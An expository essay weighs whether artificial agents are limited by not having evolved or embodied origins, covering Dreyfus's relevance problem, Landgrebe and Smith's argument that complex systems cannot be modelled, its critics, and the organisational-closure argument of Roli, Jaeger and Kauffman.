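# Whether embodied or evolved origins limit what artificial agents can do in complex real environments

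## The question, and four ways an agent's origin could limit it

An artificial agent is a program, with or without a robot body, that takes in information and chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents today are mathematical models that engineers have fitted to large datasets. Organisms, which evolved and which build and maintain themselves, acquire their abilities differently. Some philosophers and biologists hold that, because of this difference, artificial agents can apply general patterns but will fail in the unpredictable, particular situations that keep arising in streets, kitchens and markets. Others see these failures as ordinary engineering faults.

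Knowing a general rule and handling a particular case are different abilities. Suppose a driver reaches a junction after heavy rain and finds half the road under water. The signal is green, but someone who appears to be a police officer is waving cars left, into a street whose signs forbid entry. The driver knows the rule about one-way streets and knows that an officer's directions override signs. The driver must still judge whether this person is an officer or a stranded motorist warning people off, whether the wave is meant for this car or the van behind it, how far up the street the permission extends, and what to do on meeting someone who never saw the officer. One could write a rule for each of these questions, but every new rule has its own conditions, and the driver would have to recognise that they hold here. Most people get through such a junction without noticing that they used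 anything beyond the rules.

### How a network comes by its abilities

A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers start with more or less random weights, feed in examples, and measure how far each output falls from the one they wanted. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, writes out the quantity that training usually drives down, which is the average error over the data:

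$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ example inputs (a camera image of a junction, say), $y_i$ is the wanted output ("brake"), $f(x_i)$ is what the network produces, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between $f(x_i)$ and $y_i$. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps many times. Language models are first trained this way to predict the next piece of text, and are usually trained further to follow instructions and take actions. Robots often learn from recorded human movements, or from a score for how an attempt turned out.

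The formula sums only over situations in the data. The range of those situations is the training distribution, and a situation outside it is "out of distribution". The formula doesn't determine what the network does there. The network may do well if what it learned at ordinary junctions carries over, or it may do something absurd. Rare cases within the data raise a related problem, because the formula takes an average. If a million examples include three flooded junctions with an officer, a network that gets only those three wrong has an error rate of 0.0003%, so training does little to correct the mistakes. Engineers can compensate by collecting or simulating more such cases, or by giving them more weight, but only if someone has thought of them.

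An animal's abilities have a longer history. Natural selection preserved variants of body and nervous system whose bearers left more offspring, without anyone specifying the desired output. Each animal then grows from a single cell and learns from consequences that matter to it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) describes the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of this learning. A hungry or frightened rabbit sniffs around until it finds food or a hiding place. Connections in its brain strengthen according to how well the result satisfied the rabbit's own need at that moment, whereas engineers set the standard of success for the network.

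The contrast is easy to overstate. The environments in which an animal's ancestors lived are something like a training distribution for natural selection, and the ones that shaped the driver's brain had no traffic officers.

### Four claims

People who argue that origins limit artificial agents often run four claims together.

The complexity claim is that minds are systems of many interacting parts whose behaviour changes with context and history, and that no equations can capture them well enough to reproduce what they do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have developed this claim most fully. It applies directly to emulation, which means reproducing a system's behaviour in software by modelling that system. A chess program beats grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain, so a further argument is needed to show that the claim limits what artificial agents can do.

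According to the self-maintenance claim, an agent has goals of its own only if it continually produces and repairs the parts that keep it going, as organisms do ("autopoiesis" or "organisational closure" in the literature). Without such goals, the argument goes, nothing matters to the agent, so it can't tell which facts matter. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base their case on this claim. Shakeri draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to reach a similar conclusion, that an AI system lacks care and so has nothing within it from which to question the objective it optimises.

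The body claim is that competence requires embodiment, meaning a body whose senses, movements and needs shape what the agent learns and does. Its supporters can point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that a toddler's physical skills have been harder to automate than an adult's reasoning. The claim has stronger and weaker versions. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) describes agents learning what is relevant by acting in an environment and getting feedback, but the environment can be abstract or physical, so a program working inside a computer would qualify.

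The last claim, inheritance, is that competence depends on what evolution built in before any learning starts. Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, argues that general intelligence needs the layered, context-sensitive organisation that evolution reached by trial and error. Dehghani concludes that engineers should copy this organisation as a blueprint, which is advice about design and does not imply a permanent limit on artificial agents.

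These claims can be true or false separately. For example, a bacterium maintains itself but has no brain to model, and a warehouse robot has a body but doesn't have to keep itself alive. Someone persuaded by the body claim can hope that better robots will overcome the limit, while someone persuaded by the self-maintenance claim will think better robots won't help unless they also build and repair themselves. The claims also predict different failures. If the body claim is true, agents should do worst at tasks that need touch and balance, and tolerably well with spreadsheets.

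The underlying debate is whether natural and artificial cognition differ in degree or in kind. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) avoid the definitions by placing organisms, machines and mixtures of the two in common spaces of traits. They find clusters separated by large empty regions, which they attribute to evolutionary accident, physical constraints and the limits of design. In their space of systems without neurons, they interpret the empty regions as possible forms that neither evolution nor engineering has yet produced. A limit that follows from origin would have to be a gap that no engineering could fill.

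### Rules and relevance

All four claims go back to Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI of the 1960s and 1970s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had proposed that a system that manipulates symbols by formal rules has everything general intelligence requires. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and his brother Stuart, an engineer, traced that programme to an old philosophical assumption that understanding a domain means having a theory of it. They argued that everyday competence is instead know-how, which they define as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". A child who has spent years pouring and stacking things learns typical responses to typical liquids and solids. The child need not have any principles of commonsense physics in mind, and such principles may not exist at all. Experts likewise see what sort of situation they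 are in and respond to it without consulting rules.

Dreyfus's sharpest criticism concerns relevance. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, expected that a few million facts about objects would amount to common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was knowing which facts mattered in the situation at hand, not storing them. This is the relevance problem. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list what normally matters in each. But a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the frame. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of the scene, which requires another frame, and so on without end. At the flooded junction, a program can use a frame for "officer directing traffic" only after it has recognised that an officer is directing traffic.

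The frame problem, a narrower relative of this, began as a technical difficulty in logic. A programmer who describes actions in formal logic has to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that painting a box doesn't move it. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, that means nearly $M \times N$ extra statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this version by using default rules that assume things stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise.

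The solution left open the question of which facts are relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup's position changes and the teapot's doesn't, but a spoon resting in the cup moves too. Which of these facts deserves attention depends on whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued that nothing settles in advance which facts could bear on which others. Dreyfus's example is a racing bet. The horse's age, past form, jockey and competition are usually enough to go on, but other facts can matter, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A human handicapper who hears about the fight can see that it matters, even though it was not on any list of racing facts.

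The four later claims are easy to find in this material. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Heidegger's view that the relations making up an everyday context "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization", which is a short version of the complexity claim. By the end of the essay they ask for a machine with needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can suffer injury. They also suggest that a network might have to share the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections, which is the inheritance claim.

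### What learning from examples changes

A network trained on examples does not look up rules or search a list of facts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognised early on that their objection to rule-based AI therefore did not apply to it. Network modelling, they wrote, does not depend on there being a theory of every domain. One can describe the units inside a trained network as detecting features, but some of those descriptions have to change when the network learns one more association, so they never picked out fixed elements of the domain. Robotics later moved away from rules too. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) attributes the real advances in dexterous handling to trial and error and imitation, after attempts to program the skill by rule had stalled. *Transforming Agency* (2024) allows that language-model methods, once engineers extend them to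 robots, might acquire even the skilful bodily coping that Dreyfus thought was beyond machines.

The regress of frames is also much less of a problem for transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer weights each part of the input by its relevance to every other part, and it learns how to assign those weights in training. Shakeri grants that such a system can find what is relevant without an endless series of rules for identifying context.

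One part of the critique still holds, and it concerns what counts as the same type of situation. Engineers say a network generalises when it treats new cases of a type as it treated the old ones. Suppose they train one on officers directing traffic on dry roads, then show it a figure waving from floodwater, and it doesn't respond. We could say that it failed to generalise or, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out, that it had been sorting by a different feature that happened to coincide with "officer" in the training data. The training examples are consistent with both descriptions. People mostly agree on which groupings are sensible, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute to shared needs, bodies and culture. Designers can rule out silly groupings beforehand, but the network then relies on their judgement, which covers only the contexts they foresaw.

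Dreyfus reached the same conclusion by a different argument. The robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s read their sensors directly and kept no internal description of the world, but they responded to a few fixed features, so they never had to deal with changes in what was relevant. Freeman's rabbit looked more promising, since each significant experience alters how everything else smells to it. Dreyfus thought the relevance problem might not arise for such a learner. But he also thought that it would need a body and motives very much like ours to act intelligently in the human world, and he saw no chance of modeling those in detail.

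This seems too quick, because books, driving logs and recorded demonstrations show what people attended to and what they ignored. A network fitted to them may learn human groupings without having human needs. Whether it learns enough of them to handle rare cases needs testing, and the direct written tests provide little evidence. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave thirteen language-model set-ups ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building about to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which ones affect the route to the library. A follow-up closed a path and added a trip to a museum. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the smaller open ones varied. But whoever writes down the ten facts has already done most of the narrowing, and the horse's allergy is the sort of fact they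 would leave out. By contrast, *ProRAC* (2025) classified the mistakes language models made in reasoning about actions and found the frame problem and related problems, such as missing an action's indirect effects. Both tests used models that their makers have since superseded, so neither is strong evidence about current ones.

*Framing the Predictive Mind* (Reynolds, 2024) applies Dreyfus's argument to theories that treat the human brain as a device for predicting its own input, and finds some of the difficulties more acute there. If that is right, the relevance problem is partly that no one understands how people pick out what is relevant, which is weak evidence that machines can't.

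Shakeri concedes the engineering success but argues that a different limit remains. A model can put 60% on one reading of a scene and 40% on another, but on this view it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. It is hard to say what difference this makes at the junction, because a car that turns left on a 60% estimate has committed itself as far as the other traffic is concerned. Shakeri wants to ask what the machine is doing when it turns, and whether something is still missing from it depends on the answer.

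### How an origin could matter at all

What an agent does at a given moment depends on its structure at that moment and on what reaches it from outside. Its past can affect this only through what that past left behind, such as a reflex or a set of weights. So "it evolved" never fully explains a competence. The explanation must also identify what evolution produced that now gives the agent that competence.

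In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, colliding particles happen to form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate has no ancestors and has never learned anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Davidson's closest friends would notice no difference. According to a well-known family of theories, however, Swampman has no thoughts. In these theories, what a mental state is about depends on the function of the mechanisms behind it, and that function depends on what past selection preserved those mechanisms for. Because Swampman has no past, his mechanisms have no functions, so he has no beliefs or perceptions.

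Many people find that incredible. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended it by imagining a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske argued that the gauge isn't malfunctioning, because nothing designed it to measure fuel. The dispute is about meaning. If behaviour has only physical causes, Swampman gets through the flooded junction just as Davidson would. Even meaning may not require an evolutionary past, since some of these theorists accept learning as a source of functions. Whether a network's training would count is debatable, because the selection is supposed to involve no one's intentions, and engineers train networks intentionally.

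The thought experiment gives no reason to think that training can produce the structure a good driver has, or that a digital computer could run it. Perhaps only evolution can produce it in practice. But the thought experiment does mean that anyone arguing for a limit must identify something that evolved beings have now, that artificial agents lack, and that neither training nor engineering could supply. This requirement makes the body claim look weaker. A remote operator steering a car by video from an office has no body at the junction and relies on what they learned years ago through having one. If that learning is enough, a network's weights might also contain it. The self-maintenance claim has a different problem. The driver's metabolism is certainly running at the junction, but proponents of the claim have to explain what it contributes to the decision to turn left.

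### Four questions to ask of a failure

Most of the evidence for a limit consists of failures, and the cause of a failure is easy to misjudge. Four questions help identify it.

- What was new in the situation? Floods, officers and one-way streets may each be common in the training data while the combination is missing. If nothing was new, the unpredictability of the world can't explain the failure.
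- Which part failed: perception, action, judgement or choice of goal? A car that takes the officer for a pedestrian has a perception fault. One that identifies the officer correctly and still obeys the green signal has judged badly. One that ploughs through the water because its objective counts only minutes has the wrong goal. The self-maintenance claim bears on judgement and goals, and has little to say about a dirty lens.
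- How do people do in the same situation? They drive into floodwater too, and misread officers. If the cause is an artificial origin, people with the same information and the same time to act should do clearly better.
- Did more data, better sensors or different engineering later remove the failure? If so, origin was not the obstacle, because the agent was still an artificial one after the repair. If the failure persists, less follows. There may be a real limit, or nobody may have found the repair yet, or the repair may cost more than anyone wants to pay for a junction that floods once in ten years.

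## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Landgrebe runs a German company that supplies AI software for work such as insurance claims and medical billing, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as a human being, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They expect narrow AI, such as translation and image recognition, to remain useful, but they think no machine will match even a crow's general competence.

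The foreword contains the whole argument in outline. Slightly shortened, and with the labels Landgrebe and Smith use, the steps are:

- A1: An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- A2: The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1: To emulate a system's behaviour in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
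- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4: So nobody can emulate it in software.
- C: So an AGI is impossible.

The "neurocognitive system" is roughly the brain and nervous system, considered as the source of thought and behaviour. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning within the argument. The claim about crows rests on the same reasoning, since a crow's brain is also a complex system. A single microbe is one too, and *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) repeats the book's example of an archaeon, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

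Landgrebe and Smith hold that mental events are physical events in the brain and obey the laws of physics, so their argument does not require a non-physical mind. They argue that knowing these laws does not give anyone equations that predict what the brain will do. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which restates the argument, faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run the models it has and adequate models of complex systems cannot be obtained.

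### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a pendulum clock, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They also count a neural network with billions of weights as a logic system, because they consider it complicated but not complex. The book lists seven features of complex systems, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023). The city traffic examples below are only illustrations.

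| Feature | Meaning | In city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear | Electric scooters join the cars and bicycles |
| Element-dependent interactions | What one part does to another depends on what kinds of thing they are | Drivers make way for an ambulance but not for a van of the same size |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity presses a tyre down while electromagnetic forces give it grip |
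| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not reveal the path of the individual system | Years of average speeds mislead once a bridge has closed |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Fuel and electricity keep vehicles moving |
| Context dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps changing | A football match turns a quiet car park into part of the traffic |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow large | One driver brakes late and a jam forms behind |

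*Why machines will still not rule the world* treats non-ergodicity as the formal core of the argument. In a simple non-ergodic game, a fair coin adds 50% to a player's money on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Averaged over a large crowd of players, money grows by 5% a toss, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps tossing gets about as many tails as heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a toss. A forecast for that player based on the crowd's average would therefore predict a gain instead of a loss. Network training also relies on averages over data, which helps explain why Landgrebe and Smith think it will mislead in a non-ergodic world.

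The same game is non-ergodic, but one line of arithmetic describes it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not prevent a system from being modelled mathematically. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how many of the seven features a system needs for the argument to apply. Simon reads the claim as covering only systems with all seven. Landgrebe and Smith have since said that a single one is enough to make a system complex. If so, the coin game is a complex system with an exact model, and the premise that complex systems have no such models (B2) is false. The premise is much more plausible for systems that combine all seven features, as organisms do.

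### How soon prediction fails

Chaos is the easiest feature to put into numbers. Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with an initial error $\delta_0$, and errors grow exponentially at a rate $\lambda$:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance $a$. Setting $\delta(T) = a$ and solving for $T$ gives the forecast horizon:

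$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2 / 2$, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1% and can tolerate 50% can let the error grow fiftyfold, which takes about 11 days. If new instruments cut the initial error to a tenth, the horizon moves out by only $\ln 10 / \lambda$, or just under 7 days. Another tenfold improvement would add the same amount. To forecast 100 days ahead, the forecaster would have to reduce the original 1% error by a factor of more than 20 trillion.

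This limit is real, and more data or computing power can do little about it. But the formula applies to a forecast made from a single measurement, and most agents keep observing. If the same forecaster takes a new measurement every day, again with an error of 1%, the error grows only to about 1.4% before the next measurement.

When someone balances a broomstick on the palm of their hand, the smallest tilt grows exponentially, so nobody can predict where the broom will be in a minute. People still keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand, and a short control program can do the same with a motor. The limit on forecasting matters most when an agent has to commit itself long before the outcome and can't correct course later, and it affects people as much as artificial agents.

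### Impossible in what sense?

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" in three senses, but mainly to mean mathematically impossible. Something is mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution, whatever data, hardware or ingenuity people apply. It is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, and physically impossible if it would break a law of nature.

One of their examples is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

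In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects that Landgrebe and Smith give no proof of this kind. He argues that their book conflates the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Much of the book explains why existing methods fall short, which supports only the first claim, but its conclusion requires the second. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a solution would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that physicists before Newton might have said the same about understanding physics.

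The book contains one short attempt at a proof, which Simon (2024) identifies in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that every computable model is a combination of simple functions and is therefore always a model of a logic system. When a computer runs the model, they argue, all that happens is a process in the computer, which is also a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses a model with the thing it models. A weather simulation is a process in a chip, but it also represents the weather, and forecasters judge it by whether its predictions match the weather. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system's output can resemble a complex system's output without the machine becoming a complex system. That is true, but their own definition of AGI requires only that the machine cope, and whether it copes depends on its output.

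Another of their examples of mathematical impossibility counts against their argument. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies pulling on one another by gravity, but engineers can approximate the paths step by step, accurately enough for NASA's missions. As Simon points out, one NASA spacecraft collected samples from an asteroid and sent them back to Earth. Another hit an asteroid 160 metres across, some 7 million miles from Earth, and changed the asteroid's path.

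Their example of physical impossibility has a similar flaw. They write that nothing can swim anywhere in a highly viscous fluid, and cite the physicist Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem". But the theorem only rules out swimming by a motion that looks the same when run backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell. Bacteria, for which water is effectively that viscous, swim by turning corkscrew-shaped tails.

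Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But the steps from B1 to B4 rule out only one design for an AGI, the one that copies the brain, whereas the conservation of energy rules out every machine that would create energy from nothing, including designs nobody has thought of. Nobody has found a perpetual motion machine, whereas billions of human brains exist, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains are physical systems, so physics evidently permits general intelligence. They can reply that evolution produced brains without using equations and that engineers have no such option, but their argument then depends on what engineers need to build something rather than on a law like the conservation of energy.

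### Predicting a brain and matching its competence

Two experienced drivers could both get through the flooded junction without either being able to predict the other's steering from second to second. If brains are chaotic, no instrument could predict it either. (Researchers disagree about whether they are. Simon cites work suggesting that a healthy brain may operate near the edge of chaos rather than in it.) The drivers' competence doesn't depend on reproducing each other's movements, so even a proof that nobody can predict a particular brain would leave open whether something else can do what brains do.

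Simon distinguishes a token, meaning one particular thing, from a type, meaning a kind of thing. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model hurricane that grows, turns and decays as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a simulated double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, soon diverges from the real one because of tiny errors in its starting conditions, yet it still swings as a double pendulum does. Copying a particular person into software might require modelling the token, but an AGI would only require modelling the type, here a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human.

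Simon adds an analogy from 1980s music. The SP-1200, a sampling drum machine, forced beats onto a coarse grid and lost the tiny variations in timing that human drummers produce. A sceptic could have correctly said that it would never reproduce a drummer exactly, but would have needed a separate argument to show that its output wasn't music.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. He says they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, when it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do. He argues that models have to leave things out, or nobody could act on them in time. Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They reply that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that it cannot adequately model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error.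 This overstates the restriction, since probability theory routinely deals with irregular events, provided the odds stay fixed or change in a way that can be estimated.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that their definitions do not require perfection. Their book, as Simon quotes it, calls a model "adequate" when any deviation from reality is irrelevant to the model's intended purpose. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) also allows that machines can partially emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But once some inaccuracy is acceptable, whether a model is good enough depends on the task, and one has to find out by trying it, because a general theorem about complex systems cannot settle the question.

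A related problem is that the argument works only if A2 and B1 are both true in the same sense of "emulation". Rapaport quotes the book's definition, the imitation of one entity's behaviour by means of another. In that broad sense, an AGI would more or less have to emulate people, as A2 says, but B1 is false because one can imitate a thing without a predictive model of it. A parrot can imitate a telephone without knowing anything about its circuits. If emulating a system instead means modelling how it works, B1 is true by definition, but A2 becomes doubtful, since there may be other ways to get the same results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

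### Can engineers build what they cannot model?

Several critics deny that engineers must be able to predict whatever they build, an idea that lends B1 some support. In a review of the book, Saba (2022) points out that a Lisp program can rewrite itself as it runs. No general method predicts what such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of systems that cannot be completely analysed include steam engines and computers. *Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, observes that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time".

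Landgrebe and Smith insist that engineers can make a device meet its requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But in replying to other critics, they grant that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a tyre. They say a machine needs a testing scheme, which doesn't have to be mathematical. If tests can replace a model in making tyres, it isn't obvious why they couldn't in making artificial agents.

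Training complicates the argument further because it produces equations that nobody wrote. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a mathematical model, so the term covers both trained networks and theories of how the brain works. Neuroscientists are a long way from having such a theory. Landgrebe and Smith observe that the field's standard textbook runs to 1,696 pages and contains almost no mathematics. The Astral Codex Ten review gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all their connections by the time of the review, but still could not model the worm's behaviour.

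The other kind of model is a function fitted to records of what people said and did. Companies that make language models have such functions without having a theory of the brain. B2 may be true of theories and still have little bearing on fitted functions.

Landgrebe and Smith's separate objection to fitted functions is that a complex system keeps changing, so there is no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data. Saba describes their argument as it applies to self-driving cars, which may change how traffic behaves as they become more numerous, and so make their own training data out of date.

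This is the problem of out-of-distribution situations again, with the useful addition that the agent may cause the shift. But human experience also goes out of date. How much an agent's performance declines depends on how fast its surroundings change, how quickly its makers update it, and how much of what it learned still applies. These factors vary by agent and environment, and mathematics alone can't determine them.

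Landgrebe and Smith also argue that there are too many possible conversations for anyone to collect enough of them to train a machine to converse. If every remark allows 1,000 sensible replies, a chain of four replies can go a trillion ways. The same reasoning would also suggest that no program could master Go, which has around $10^{170}$ legal positions, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best players after seeing only a tiny fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that result and explain it by the game's fixed rules and confined setting. In other words, the game is regular enough for a program to apply what it learned to new positions. The number of possible conversations does not show whether conversation is regular enough for the same thing to happen, and children also learn to talk from a tiny sample of them.

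### Routes that do not copy the brain

B1 to B4 concern emulation, so the argument must also exclude the alternatives. Landgrebe and Smith do this in section 3.3.3 of the book and in a later chapter on "digital immortality", which covers proposals such as enhancing human brains by surgery. One of their reasons, which Rapaport quotes from chapter 3, is that any AI agent must cope with "a complex-system-generated environment". Streets, markets and conversations are complex, as brains are, so an engineer who didn't try to model a human driver would still have to model the traffic.

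Simon calls this the argument from coping and replies with a dilemma about what "coping" means. If it means handling the weather or the stock market as well as someone with an accurate model of them would, then people can't cope either. They don't know whether it will rain on their street a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, as people do when they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, then it doesn't require accurate models of complex systems, and a computer could in principle do it too.

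Landgrebe and Smith respond that the argument, as Simon states it, is his and not theirs, and they agree that it fails. Simon traces it to an earlier paper of theirs. The concession weakens their position even if the argument isn't theirs. If people get by in a complex environment without adequate models of it, the complexity of the environment is no reason to think that an artificial agent needs such models. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say what people use instead and why a program couldn't use it.

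Their answer uses a special sense of intelligence, taken from the philosopher Max Scheler. An organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately and suddenly, without trial and error, to a situation new to it and to its species. They say AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it can't solve problems of a kind it has never met, and any creativity in its play belongs to the engineers who designed it. One can at least test this claim about behaviour. The definition also sets a high standard for animals, which often solve new problems by trial and error.

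### What the second edition says about language models

The first edition appeared shortly before ChatGPT. In the revised edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument unchanged and say that it already applies to large language models. They argue, also in reply to critics, that such a model computes the most likely continuation of a text from patterns in its training data and understands neither the question nor the answer. Although it can produce text on almost any topic, they still call it narrow AI because its training data are finite and it can respond only to prompts about what those data contain.

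A person's experience is finite too, so having finite data does not by itself make an ability narrow. The stronger part of the claim, that language models cannot go beyond their data, is hard to maintain now that AI systems have proved theorems nobody had proved before. The foreword's argument does not depend on whether these systems understand what they write, because under the book's definition a machine that copes well enough is an AGI even if it understands nothing.

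Landgrebe and Smith devote several chapters to language, and Rapaport quotes their view that mastering it is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Fjelland discusses one of their examples, the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, on the speakers' social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. Fjelland takes this to show that a machine would have to understand the whole situation. The example illustrates well the relevance problem that Hubert Dreyfus described. But a speaker can pause at the right moment without predicting the conversation, and one can measure how well a machine does this. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten judged that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning, while their use of language in context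 remained uncertain.

Not all critics think the argument fails. Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but finds the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, far too comforting, because machines without general intelligence can still gain a great deal of power over people who rely on them and let their own skills decay. One of Fjelland's examples is an airline captain who took over when the autopilot disengaged, pulled the lever back when the plane needed its nose down, and crashed. Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that if complex systems defy mathematical analysis, engineers may build intelligent ones anyway and then be unable to formally guarantee their safety.

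### Which premise carries the weight

A believer in AGI can readily accept that the brain is complex (B3) and that nobody can predict a particular brain in detail for long (a modest form of B2). Accepting both concedes very little, because the conclusion depends on A2, the premise that AGI requires emulating the brain. Landgrebe and Smith support A2 by saying that programs built in other ways cannot cope with new situations in a changing world. They present this as a result of mathematics, but it is a prediction about what artificial agents will do, so it has to be tested against the agents' record.

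The strongest evidence against the argument would be an agent that was not modelled on a brain and handled many kinds of unfamiliar situation as well as a crow or a person. Success at one task would not be enough, since Landgrebe and Smith allow for any amount of narrow AI. Failures would support their argument if they clustered where the surroundings had changed, if people would have avoided them, and if engineers could not remove them. B2 can be tested separately on weather models, since the atmosphere has most of the features on their list.

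Such tests are worth little unless both sides agree beforehand on what would count as success. Landgrebe and Smith credit AlphaGo's originality to its engineers and call a language model narrow however many subjects it covers. With enough reinterpretation, no achievement could count against them. Their remark about crows is more useful, because researchers can give a crow and a machine the same unfamiliar puzzles and decide in advance how many each has to solve.

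## The argument that no algorithm can find new uses for things

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weaker for machines that don't copy the brain, but a second argument covers those machines too. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can improvise, that is, use a thing in a way nobody had provided for. By "algorithm" they mean any process that could run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. This includes neural networks and robot control software.

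Their argument has five steps:

1. An organism keeps itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it.
2. It therefore has goals, and its surroundings offer it ways of reaching them.
3. Nobody can list the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
4. An algorithm works by deduction within categories that someone fixed beforehand.
5. So an algorithm can't discover a new use, even if it controls a robot.

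Since general intelligence requires improvisation, they conclude that ordinary computers will never have it. They leave room for machines built out of living cells.

### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

Roli and colleagues use the word "constraint" for something that shapes a process while staying largely unchanged itself, such as an enzyme that speeds up a chemical reaction or the blood vessels that steer nutrients around the body. Machines have constraints too, such as the walls of an engine's cylinder, but someone made them elsewhere and installed them. In an organism, the processes that the constraints shape also produce the constraints, which is called organisational closure.

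In *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a February 2026 talk, Jaeger illustrates it with a cell. The cell links amino acids into chains, which fold into working proteins only if the acidity and salt levels inside the cell are right. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those levels by letting some substances through and pumping others, and these proteins are themselves folded chains. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. Jaeger contrasts the cell with a computer that runs the factory where its own parts are made. Something else must have made the factory's machines, and tracing back what made each machine eventually leads to people.

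The comparison between the cell and the factory is a little unfair, because no cell made its own first parts either. It got them from its parent cell. A factory that people built once, and that then made all its own replacement parts, would be in much the same position. Nobody has built such a factory, and today's computers are nothing like one, but the regress doesn't show that it is impossible.

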